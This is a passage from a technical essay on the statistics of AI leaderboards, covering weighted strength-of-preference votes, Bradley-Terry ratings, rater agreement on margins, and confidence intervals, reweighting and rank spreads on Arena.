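| 10 | 175 | 120 | 66 points |

A leads by 39 points among slight votes and 70 points among strong ones. Raising the weight on strong votes moves the combined lead toward 70 points because A does better among those votes. If all 70 decisive voters had said their preferred model was "much better", every weight would give the same 50-point lead.

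Weighted ratings also no longer predict how often a model wins. With strong votes weighted triple, A's predicted share of decisive votes is 58.3 percent, but it won 57.1 percent. The error is small here because the strong and slight votes split similarly between A and B. If all of A's wins were strong and all of B's were slight, the predicted share would be 80 percent.

### Weighted votes are not extra votes

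At triple weight, the weights of the 70 decisive votes add up to 120. Software that treats weights as counts will calculate the uncertainty as if 120 people had voted, although 25 people account for 75 of the 120. The number of equally weighted votes that would carry the same information, called the effective sample size, is approximately

effective votes = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

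The 45 slight votes add 45 to the sum of squared weights, and the 25 strong votes add 25 × 9 = 225, so the effective number of votes is 120² / 270, or about 53. Tripling the weight of strong votes makes the data look 71 percent larger but reduces the information by about a quarter.

| Weight of a strong vote | Sum of weights | Effective votes | Standard error, usual formula | Standard error, corrected |
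|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 42 points | 42 points |
| 2 | 95 | 62 | 36 points | 45 points |
| 3 | 120 | 53 | 32 points | 48 points |
| 10 | 295 | 34 | 21 points | 60 points |

With triple weights, A's lead is 1.8 standard errors above zero under the usual formula. The corrected figure is 1.2, the same as without weights, so the weighting adds no evidence that A is better.

Rescaling the weights to add up to 70 doesn't solve the problem, because the usual formula then gives a standard error of 42 points instead of 48. Resampling works only if it draws from the 70 original votes rather than from 120 copied rows.

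It is safer to give strong votes a weight of 1 and slight votes a weight of one third. The lead is still 58 points, but the weights add up to only 40, so the usual formula overstates the uncertainty instead of understating it. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for an arena that rates computer-using agents, keeps the weight of every comparison at or below 1.

### HEART

*HEART* (2026) weights human votes by strength. It compares replies by people and AI models in 300 conversations where someone seeks emotional support. Five raters judge each pair, choosing a winner and marking the strength of the win from "+" to "+++++". The Bradley-Terry fit weights these votes from 1 to 5. If four raters prefer one reply by "+" and the fifth prefers the other by "+++++", the fifth rater outweighs the other four.

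According to the paper's methods, judges could not choose a tie, yet the paper reports ties in 17.4 percent of comparisons between people and models. A tie has no strength on the 1-to-5 scale, so it is unclear how these comparisons were used in the fit.

The confidence intervals have a more serious problem. *HEART* sets a model's standard error, in log-odds, to √(1/n), where n is the number of comparisons involving the model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each vote adds p(1 − p) to the information about a rating, where p is the predicted chance of winning. This is at most ¼, when the two sides are level. The information from n votes is therefore at most n/4, and the standard error is one over its square root:

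standard error ≥ 2/√n

*HEART*'s intervals are thus at most half as wide as they should be, even with equal weights and opponents whose ratings are known exactly. The weights make the standard error larger still, at least 2.2/√n if raters used all five strengths equally often. Raters who judge the same two replies are also likely to agree more than raters who judge different replies, which further reduces the information in the votes.

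The error matters at the top of *HEART*'s leaderboard, where GPT-5 has 1,611.8 points and Polaris 4.0 has 1,604.0. (Hippocratic AI, which employs some of the paper's authors, makes Polaris.) If the 18 entries shared the paper's 42,000 comparisons evenly, each took part in about 4,670. *HEART*'s formula then gives the 7.8-point gap a standard error of about 3.6 points, so GPT-5 seems clearly ahead. If the standard error is doubled to 7.2 points, chance could easily explain the gap.

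### Combining several raters

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, combined evaluators' judgments before fitting the ratings. They tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and data analyses. Evaluators saw two agents' work alongside a professional's and judged which agent came closer to completing the project acceptably and whose work was better overall. They could answer "equal" to either question. The answer about quality counted only if both agents had completed the project.

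Two evaluators judge each pair of deliverables, and a third joins if they disagree. A majority for one agent counts as 1 for that agent and 0 for the other. A majority for "equal" or a three-way split counts as 0.5 for each. For each pair of agents, Mazeika and colleagues average these results over all the projects on which they compared the two, at least 10 and typically 25. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model to the averages, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000 points. They compute confidence intervals by resampling whole projects, so that three evaluations of one project don't count as independent evidence.

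The published ratings don't quite reproduce the results used to calculate them. They imply that the seven agent setups would beat the professionals 4.1 percent of the time on average, but evaluators judged the agents' work at least as good in only 1.6 percent of cases. By the score equation, a plain maximum likelihood fit that gave these seven pairings equal weight would match the professionals' average record. A penalty on extreme ratings could explain the difference.

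Majority voting also widens the gaps between ratings. Suppose each voter independently prefers A with probability 57.1 percent, as in the running example without ties. A majority of three would prefer A 60.6 percent of the time, raising A's lead from 50 points to 75, and panels of five would raise it to 94. Averaging the individual votes would leave it at 50. Ratings based on majorities predict what a panel will choose, so their gaps aren't comparable with those on an arena where individuals vote.

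The choice between majorities and averages can also change the ranking. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a card-game tournament for AI agents with 2,000 games in each match, so winning a match is like winning a majority vote. One agent won 8 of its 19 matches, taking an average of 64.6 percent of the games in them, and narrowly lost the other 11, taking an average of 46.1 percent. It ranked second in a Bradley-Terry fit to individual games but ninth by matches won. In a larger tournament of 50 agents, 23 ranked at least two places higher or lower by matches than by games.

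Wang and colleagues average graded votes and exclude pairs of answers whose average rounds to zero. They collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no tie option, kept the three most similar, and rounded their mean. Votes of −1, −1 and +1, for example, average −0.33, which rounds to zero. Such pairs made up 22 percent of the samples. They also excluded another 10 percent of tasks because even the three most similar votes were far apart.

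These steps raised the agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is automatic, since keeping the most similar votes and removing disputed pairs would increase agreement even if the original votes were poor. The filter may help train a reward model, but it would distort a leaderboard. If an arena kept only the pairs on which all three voters agreed, A's 50-point lead would become 150.

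### Changing the label values can reverse the order

In the altered example from the section on graded models, A has 5 strong wins and 35 slight ones, while B has 20 strong wins and 10 slight ones. The other 30 votes are ties. With "slightly better" worth 1, the result depends on the value of "much better":

| Value of "much better" | Lead in the weighted fit | Mean signed margin for A |
|---|---|---|
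| 1 | A by 50 points | +0.10 |
| 2 | B by 18 points | −0.05 |
| 3 | B by 58 points | −0.20 |
| 10 | B by 157 points | −1.25 |

Researchers have used values across this whole range. Cohere's merged grades correspond to the first row, and Wang and colleagues' weights to the third. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that the reward model INF-ORM was trained using 1 for "slightly better", 3 for "better" and 10 for "much better". According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Meta's Llama 2 developers instead subtracted 0, 1, 2 or 3 from the gap between two answers' scores, from "negligibly better" up to "significantly better". The loss therefore favors wider gaps for stronger preferences. The paper calls such adjustments arbitrary because it is unclear what assumptions about human judgment would lead to them.

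Using a fixed set of values also assumes that judges use the labels the same way. When Li and colleagues compared two AI judges on Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus called an answer "significantly better" much less often than GPT-4 Turbo did, and it often treated errors in code and mathematics as minor. If "significantly better" counts triple, this difference affects the ratings even when both judges choose the same winners.

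Evaluators can check whether their conclusion depends on the label values by calculating where the order changes. In the altered example, it changes at the ratio of 1.67 found earlier, so the winner depends on values that the voters did not choose. In the running example, A leads among both slight and strong votes, so no positive values would put B ahead.

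## What margins add and what they distort

Using margins in the cumulative model makes a leaderboard's ratings more precise, and a rating gap still describes the log-odds of winning. Averaging signed margins instead changes what the ratings measure, so a model can move up the leaderboard by winning less often but by larger margins. Whether margins are worth collecting depends on how much precision they add and whether people mean the same thing by "much better".

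### How much information a margin carries

Fisher information measures how sharply votes pin down a rating. The more there is, the faster the likelihood falls as the rating moves away from its best value. The standard error is roughly one over the square root of the total information. In the cumulative model, if the cut-points are already known, the average vote contributes

information per vote = (1 − sum of the cubed probabilities of each answer) / 3

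For a forced choice between two evenly matched models, this gives 0.25, as before. Dividing the answers into finer grades raises the figure, but never above one third.

In the running example, the average share on each side was 12.5 percent for "much better" and 22.5 percent for "slightly better", with 30 percent ties. If two level models would receive those shares, the information per vote at different leads is:

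| Lead | Forced choice | Win, tie, loss | Five-point scale | Gain from margins over win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.250 | 0.296 | 0.315 | 7% |
| 100 points | 0.230 | 0.283 | 0.314 | 11% |
| 200 points | 0.183 | 0.245 | 0.308 | 26% |
| 400 points | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.260 | 95% |

Margins add little when the models are close. With 100 votes on two equally strong models, they reduce the standard error of the lead from 32 points to 31. At a 400-point lead, they reduce it from 48 points to 34. The stronger model then wins so predictably that another win adds little information, but its wins still vary in strength. Of all votes, 59 percent would be "much better" and 26 percent "slightly better" in its favor.

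The top fifteen models on Arena's text leaderboard were within 34 points of each other in November 2026, so margins would add about 7 percent to the information in a vote between any two of them. Even an infinitely fine scale would add only about 13 percent. Margins also take time to give. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing. Clicking one of five buttons is probably quicker than naming a price, but for close models the extra time could still offset much of the gain.

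The case for using margins is stronger for a new model with few votes. The model that won its first 12 votes against one opponent had no finite Bradley-Terry rating without a prior. If 7 of those wins were "slightly better" and 5 were "much better", the cumulative model with the cut-points above estimates its lead at 358 points, with a standard error of about 95. That estimate is still imprecise, but it rules out a lead of 1,000 points, which the wins alone cannot do.

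All these figures assume that strength labels follow the statistical model perfectly. Suppose instead that half the people who name a winner choose between "slightly" and "much" at random, in the usual proportions. The gain from margins then falls from 7 percent to less than 2 for evenly matched models, and from 95 percent to 20 at a 400-point lead, where the gain is largest and depends most on people reporting strength reliably.

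### Do people agree on strength?

The usual evidence that raters agree on margins is the quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On a scale from −3 to +3, a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1.

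Wang and colleagues found an agreement of 0.49 in HelpSteer2 before filtering, which was a kappa of this kind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for a set of judgments with four raters per pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2 when the preference is calculated from the difference between two answers' separate scores. The gap between 0.389 and 0.49 suggests that people agree more when they grade a comparison directly, although the two calculations used somewhat different samples and categories.

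For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher kappa, 0.890 across 40,476 pairs of answers, after the same kind of filtering. This does not show that raters agree on strength. If two raters always agreed on the winner but picked the strength (1, 2 or 3) at random, kappa would still be 0.857, because most of the possible disagreement on this scale is about which answer won.

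Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a more direct test on HelpSteer3. They set aside one rater's judgment, kept the cases in which the other raters agreed on the winner, and checked whether the excluded rater chose the same one. When the other raters' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5, the excluded rater agreed 96.35 percent of the time. When it was higher, the excluded rater agreed in all 3,929 cases. They conclude that strength labels carry information, but caution that the result doesn't show that the labels are equally spaced.

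The filter explains the perfect agreement because it had already removed any pair whose three remaining judgments differed by more than two steps. If the other raters' average is above 1.5, at least one of them answered 2 or 3, so a vote for the other answer would be at least three steps away and the pair would not be in the data. The published counts, 7,165 set-aside votes from 2,467 pairs, fit exactly three judgments per pair. This test could therefore hardly have found disagreement with strong labels, though such labels might still predict agreement in unfiltered judgments.

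HelpSteer2 provides some better evidence that margin labels are meaningful. Its raters scored each answer for helpfulness before comparing the two, and the gap between the scores correlated at 0.90 with the final preference. Of the strongest preferences, 93.4 percent had a gap of 3 or 4 points on the five-point helpfulness scale. But the same people gave both judgments in one sitting, so this mainly shows that raters are consistent with themselves.

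Some of the noise comes from the answers, because a model gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024), raters judged five pairs of summaries of each of 100 news articles, always from the same two models. Raters picked the same model across the five pairs only 46 percent of the time. A judgment of "much better" may therefore reflect one lucky answer, and giving it extra weight in a rating model would increase the effect of luck on the ratings.

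### One person's "much better" is another's "slightly better"

Two companies supplied HelpSteer3's raters. Raters from Scale AI judged general, science and coding prompts, and most often gave preferences near +2 or −2. Preferences clustered around zero among raters from Translated, who judged prompts in other languages. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained raters differently, intentionally or not. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the answers. The labels alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

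Differences in how people use the scale can change a rating substantially. In the example of the 12 wins, the cut-point for "much better" was a felt difference of 338 points. If those 12 voters actually chose "much better" whenever they felt a difference of at least 250 points, the same votes would imply a lead of 295 points instead of 358. More votes from the same people would not correct the error.

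Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) argue in *ResponseRank* that preference strength should be compared only within a group where the signal of strength means the same thing, such as one rater's judgments. Their method ranks each rater's comparisons by strength, then uses only that order to train a reward model to give stronger preferences wider gaps between the two answers' scores. The signal can be a label or something indirect, such as response time, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. Comparing times only within each rater keeps a slow, careful rater's preferences from being counted as weak.

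In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same accuracy. A regression that treated response times as comparable across raters did worse than a fit that ignored the times.

The results with real people were weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers gave four judgments per pair of answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. They scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2:

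- Agreement among the four raters, used as the signal of strength, raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry.
- The raters' own strength labels raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).
- Response time did poorly, perhaps because raters also had to fill in categories and reasons, which took up time unrelated to the strength of their preference.

Agreement among four people is different evidence from one person's margin, and a leaderboard that counts every vote separately already uses agreement. The experiment is therefore a better argument for collecting more votes than for asking each voter how strongly they feel.

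ResponseRank also needs several judgments from each person. With only one, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model and doesn't use strength, so it would have few judgments per person to sort on an arena whose visitors vote only two or three times.

### Choices compared with absolute scores

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports well-known experiments on whether people judge better by choosing or by scoring. The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. Half the tasks, at random, asked for a number for every item, and the rest asked which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the scores into choices to compare error rates.

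| Task | Error, choices | Error, scores | Median time, choices | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
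| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" for those tasks means disagreement among workers. Choices had less error and took less time in every task. The design may explain part of the time saved, because presenting items in pairs probably required fewer answers.

The lower error rates for direct choices suggest that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. If they did, asking for scores would never lose information, because scores can always be turned into choices. Similarly, in HelpSteer2, raters consistently preferred one of two answers in 45.5 percent of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

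A choice carries less detail than a score, however, so fewer errors don't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values in three tasks from five workers' answers, after putting the estimates on a common scale:

| Task | Squared error, choices | Squared error, scores | Rank correlation, choices | Rank correlation, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
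| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Choices recovered the order better than scoring in all three. They also recovered the values clearly better for city distances, where scoring was much noisier. For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, the two methods recovered the values about equally well.

Their theory shows that the error of both methods falls at the same rate as judgments accumulate, so the better method depends on the noise and not on the number of judgments. It gives only very loose limits on the noise level at which one method overtakes the other. Choices are guaranteed to be more accurate only if the standard deviation of the noise in scores is at least nine times that of the noise in choices, and scores only if it is at most 1.4 percent as large. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both noise levels in a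 small trial on items whose true values are known.

Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 people judge ten paintings by choosing between pairs, by giving stars and by assigning any positive number they liked. When asked which ranking best matched their taste, 243 people picked the pairwise ranking, 107 the star ranking and 98 the free-number ranking. The pairwise ranking had an advantage because it used 45 judgments per person, while the others used 10 each. Free numbers took the longest per question, and many people found it hard to keep their scale consistent.

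Neither experiment tested graded comparisons. Someone who calls A "much better" than B still sees both answers and doesn't have to remember a scale for single items. The results are a good reason not to replace comparisons with scores out of ten, but they don't show that adding a strength label to a comparison does any harm.

### Combining comparisons and ratings

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both ratings and comparisons. Its model, SCoRa, treats a rating of a single item as a comparison with an imaginary item of average appeal, whose position it estimates from the data. This puts both on one scale, much as the imaginary "bad" model gives ratings a zero point.

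They tested it on 100 simulated items. When a comparison cost the same as a rating and the items were chosen at random, comparisons did only slightly better than ratings, and mixing the two didn't help. They then changed the setting to favor a mixture by making comparisons cost 3 or 8 times as much as ratings, making a few items far better than the rest, and giving the most weight to errors about the best items. They collected the ratings first, then concentrated the comparisons on the items that had rated well.

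In this setting, a mixture of ratings and comparisons always did best, with the ratings identifying the good items and the comparisons ordering them. In one version, the model also received each item's group, out of five. There, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 when the whole budget went to either method alone, and around 0.9 with any split that gave each method at least a tenth of the budget.

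Judgments on a continuous scale also reached accuracy similar to that of yes-or-no judgments with far smaller budgets, 500 to 1,500 units against 5,000 to 20,000. Part of the difference comes from the assumption that each continuous comparison used 3 units and each yes-or-no comparison used 8. In number of comparisons, the gap is about four- or fivefold. The simulation also favored continuous judgments because some items were very far apart, where margins help most, and the simulated judges used the scale perfectly. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that noise may affect continuous judgments more in practice.

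For an AI leaderboard, the assumption that ratings and comparisons take different amounts of effort is doubtful. Most of the work in judging a long answer is reading it, and a voter who has read two answers can rate both and compare them with a few clicks. Asking for both therefore adds little work, but it also removes the difference in effort that made mixing them attractive in the simulations.

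### Frequency of winning or average intensity

Even if people reported margins perfectly, a leaderboard's designers would still have to choose what it should measure. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, regardless of how strongly people feel. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. A least-squares fit to how much people value each option instead ranks options by their average value.

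One example of the difference is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

Suppose 80 of 100 users each gain 1 unit of value from a change and the other 20 each lose 10. The change wins 80 percent of the votes but lowers the average by 1.2 units. If the 80 say "slightly better" and the 20 say "much worse" on a five-point scale, the mean signed margin still favors the change, at +0.4, because "much worse" counts only twice as much as "slightly better". Averaging ordinary margins is therefore a poor way to measure intensity when the stakes differ widely.

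Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which answer won can always find the model its developer would prefer, so they ask people to value the difference between answers in money. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, and the other is better on two prompts where the difference is worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three votes. Repeating the votes doesn't solve the problem. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, or one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

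Their argument is convincing for training, where a developer has to decide which faults to fix, but the measurement is less reliable. Nobody actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to make them comparable, which assumes that everyone's preferences are about equally strong overall. Training on the amounts reduced the error in predicting new ones by 56 percent compared with training on choices alone. Some of that reduction is expected, since the model trained on choices alone was not trained on any amounts.

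Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues for measuring how often a model wins rather than by how much. A win rate of 65 percent means the same thing whatever scale the judges have in mind, and it can be used to decide whether a new model beats the current one often enough to replace it. Win margins add information only if they can be trusted. Sood's data come from an AI judge that gave 61 percent of answers the same score, 0.85. When its scores for two answers differed, a stronger AI judge preferred the higher-scoring answer 73.6 percent of the time. People may use scales better than that judge did. Sood accepts that win rates are not enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

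Average intensity is also easier for a few people to sway. In the running example, A's signed margins add up to +15. Suppose one enthusiast for B adds eight votes, all "much better". The total becomes −1 and B takes the lead, although A still has more wins, 40 to 38. The same eight votes could come, without any bad intent, from someone who calls every preference "much better".

Rating models by how often they win suits a public leaderboard, where the voters are strangers and the prompts range from jokes to tax questions. It also suits a company choosing a default model for many small requests of similar importance. A hospital should care more about the strength of each preference, because one dangerous answer can outweigh many slightly clearer ones. So should a buyer deciding whether a better model is worth a higher price. For these users, a leaderboard could publish how often each model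 loses badly next to its ordinary rating, which avoids having to decide how many slight wins offset a bad loss. In the running example, voters found A much worse in 10 percent of comparisons and B much worse in 15 percent.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have fitted an AI leaderboard with and without margins to the same human votes. Cohere's check on merged grades came closest, but it used win rates against one fixed competitor instead of fitting ratings. The reward models trained on HelpSteer2 are less direct evidence. Weighting stronger preferences more heavily helped, but using the same labels to require a wider gap between the two answers' scores did not change the overall RewardBench score.

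A proper test would fit ratings with and without margins to part of an arena's votes, then predict the winners of the remaining votes, separately for closely and unevenly matched models. If the calculations above are right, margins would barely improve predictions among the leading models and would help most with new models and uneven matches. The test would also show how many models change rank when ratings measure the average intensity of preference, which can't be calculated in advance.

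## How certain a rating and a rank are

In the running example, A won 40 of the 70 decisive votes, which puts it 50 rating points ahead. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 28 percent of the time. A confidence interval shows how large the error due to chance could be. It is a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 percent.

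### The standard error of a lead

Let p be A's share of n independent decisive votes. From sample to sample, that share varies with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), or 5.9 percentage points here. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the lead is

√(p(1 − p)/n) / (p(1 − p)) = 1/√(np(1 − p)) = √(1/wins + 1/losses)

With 40 wins and 30 losses, the standard error is 0.242 in log-odds, or 42 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 82 points, on either side of the estimated 50-point lead, so A's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from −32 to +132 points. With the same 4-to-3 split, it would take about 190 votes for the interval to exclude zero.

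For closely matched models p(1 − p) is about ¼, and Kovuru and Jannu calculate that the interval then extends about 681/√n points either way. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many votes:

| Desired precision | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| ±50 points | about 190 |
| ±20 points | about 1,200 |
| ±10 points | about 4,600 |
| ±5 points | about 18,500 |
| ±1 point | about 464,000 |

Google's two leading models on Arena were 7 points apart in November 2026. Arena would need about 19,300 direct votes between two models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of that size from those votes alone. The average pair has about 100 direct votes, so most of the precision has to come from votes against other models.

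Votes on lopsided pairs carry less information, so a pair in which one model wins 90 percent of the time needs nearly three times as many votes as an evenly matched pair for the same precision. Chiang and colleagues tested a sampling rule that favors the pairs whose confidence intervals would shrink most with another vote. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the pairwise win rates to a set precision, while random sampling needed 6,800. The difference was small for the ratings, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random sampling.

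LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) required 3,000 votes before a new model was listed, or fewer if its interval separated it from its neighbors. With 3,000 decisive votes against closely matched opponents whose ratings are known exactly, the interval is about ±12 points. Stopping early once a gap appears makes false gaps more common, because each check can show one by chance. Votes collected after the listing gradually correct them.

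### The bootstrap and the sandwich

The simple formula for two models does not apply to hundreds of them, so the bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by simulation. It draws as many votes as the original data contain, with replacement, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the ratings and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of a model's refitted ratings form its interval. In the running example, most resamples contain between 32 and 48 wins for A, which gives an interval from about −30 to +136 points, close to the one from the formula.

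Refitting the ratings to millions of votes 1,000 times is slow. On July 23, 2025, Arena replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form interval and reported that the two agreed closely. Chiang and colleagues had already compared the methods in simulations and chosen the closed form because it gave narrower intervals in large samples, but according to the changelog, the leaderboard kept using the bootstrap until then.

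The new interval uses the "sandwich" formula. For two models it is

standard error² = sum of (y − p)² / (sum of p(1 − p))²

where y is the result of a vote and p its predicted value. The numerator measures how much the votes actually varied around the predictions. If they varied as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the numerator is about the same as the sum of p(1 − p), and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With many models, the sums become matrices, and the matrix for the actual variation sits between two copies of another, hence the name.

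In the running example, A leads by 35 points after 100 votes when ties count as half-wins. The usual formula treats every vote as a win or a loss and gives a standard error of 35 points. But 30 of the votes were ties, whose value of 0.5 is close to the predicted 0.55, so the results varied less than that formula assumes. The sandwich formula gives a standard error of 29 points, which narrows the interval from ±68 to ±57.

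Chiang and colleagues note that the sandwich estimator also stays valid in large samples when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. It then measures the uncertainty of the best-fitting ratings, though those ratings may still describe some pairs poorly.

### Reweighting

Arenas don't show every pair of models equally often. Under LMArena's 2025 policy, a new model had a sampling weight of 5, a top-ten model 3 and most others 1. If LMArena drew each model in proportion to its weight, it would pair any two new models about 25 times as often as any two models with a weight of 1.

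Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's term in the log-likelihood by the probability of showing that pair. A pair shown ten times as often supplies ten times as many votes, but each counts a tenth as much. This estimates the ratings that would fit best if every pair were shown equally often. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* uses the same correction in its analysis of Arena votes.

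The three models from the section on wins and losses show what reweighting changes. A beats B by 40 to 30, B beats C by 42 to 28, and A and C split evenly, a pattern that no single set of ratings can match. If the win rates stay the same and only the number of votes per pair changes, the unweighted ratings are:

| Votes collected | A's lead over B | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every pair | +10 points | +30 points |
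| Ten times as many for A against B | +44 points | +13 points |
| Ten times as many for A against C | −7 points | +13 points |

In the last row B overtakes A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Reweighting restores the first row in every case.

If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, one set of ratings would describe all three pairs, and uneven sampling would make some ratings less precise but would not bias them. Sampling rates bias an unweighted fit only when no single set of ratings describes all the pairs, because the fitted ratings are then a compromise that gives the most weight to the pairs with the most votes.

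The correction makes the ratings less precise. Suppose there are 700 votes for A against B and 70 for each of the other two pairs. An unweighted fit estimates A's lead over B with a standard error of about 13 points. Reweighting raises the standard error to about 21 because the fit then relies less on the 700 votes and more on the other 140. When Arena introduced an improved version of reweighting in July 2025, it reported wider intervals and more ties, especially in arenas with few votes per model.

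### Are reweighted scores unbiased?

Arena (2026) claims in its policy, updated in April, that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". This is too strong, because the mathematics in Chiang and colleagues' paper requires every pair to have some chance of appearing, and reweighting can't make up for a pair that never does. Arena retires models, so many of the 427 on its text leaderboard can never be compared directly with newer ones.

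Without votes between A and C, for example, A leads B by 50 points and C by 120, as calculated earlier, instead of by 10 and 40. No weighting of the other votes can correct this. Arena has to assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds for pairs that never meet, but if it did hold, there would be no sampling bias to correct. Rare pairs are also a problem, because a handful of votes may have to count as much as thousands.

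What the ratings estimate also depends on how one chooses to weight the pairs of models. If every pair of the 427 models counts equally, the 105 pairs among the top fifteen make up about 0.1 percent of the total weight. Where the Bradley-Terry model fails, a leading model's rating then depends mostly on its results against much weaker models. Someone choosing between the leaders might prefer ratings based on the leaders' results against each other.

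Reweighting removes the bias from showing some pairs more often than others, as long as every pair has some chance of being shown. It doesn't correct for who votes or what they ask.

### Rank spread

Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a unique rank based on its score and, next to it, a rank spread. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank the model could hold, given all models' confidence intervals:

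- The best rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

Suppose three models have these ratings:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,110 | 1,100 to 1,120 | 1–2 |
| Q | 1,095 | 1,085 to 1,105 | 1–3 |
| R | 1,080 | 1,070 to 1,090 | 2–3 |

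The bottom of P's interval is 10 points above the top of R's, so P could rank below Q but not below R. Q's interval overlaps both of the others, so Q could hold any rank.

Arena also considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition P and R are tied, because both spreads include rank 2, even though their intervals are clearly separate. The rank spread is therefore less informative than the intervals it comes from for comparing two particular models.

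Kovuru and Jannu calculate rank ranges by simulation instead. They draw a random rating for each agent from the bell curve around its estimate, rank the agents, and repeat. For each agent, they report the range of ranks that covers 95 percent of the draws and the share of draws in which it came first. Buyers often want to know that share, which a rank spread doesn't provide.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference

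If two ratings have the same standard error, s, their 95 percent intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s. But it's unlikely that one rating is far too high while the other is far too low. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Waiting for the intervals to separate requires a gap 41 percent larger, or twice as many votes for the same gap.

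In the sample output of LMArena's Arena-Rank package, DeepSeek R1 has a rating of 1,074.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1,061.3, and their intervals overlap by 0.03 points. If the errors in the two ratings are roughly independent, the 13-point difference is about 2.75 standard errors, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 23 points. That is good evidence that R1 was ahead in those votes, even though the intervals overlap.

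Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal either. Critics of Arena argued that the same model, submitted twice, had received substantially different scores. Arena pointed out in a published response that the scores were 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 ± about 20, so their intervals overlapped. Arena was right that chance could explain the 15-point gap. But the interval for the difference runs from about −19 to +49 points, so if these had been two different models, the same figures would also be consistent with a large difference between them.

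### Comparing many models at once

An interval for each difference solves the problem for one pair chosen in advance, but a leaderboard lets readers make thousands of comparisons. If the top fifteen models were all equally good, testing their 105 pairs at the 5 percent level would produce about five false differences on average.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Marginal coverage means that each interval has a 95 percent chance of containing its model's true rank, while simultaneous coverage means that there is a 95 percent chance that all the intervals do. Only simultaneous coverage remains valid when a reader picks out a model because of its position in the ranking. For example, if ten equally good models have independent ratings with marginal 95 percent intervals, the interval of the model that comes first will miss its true rating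 about 22 percent of the time, because that model came first partly by luck.

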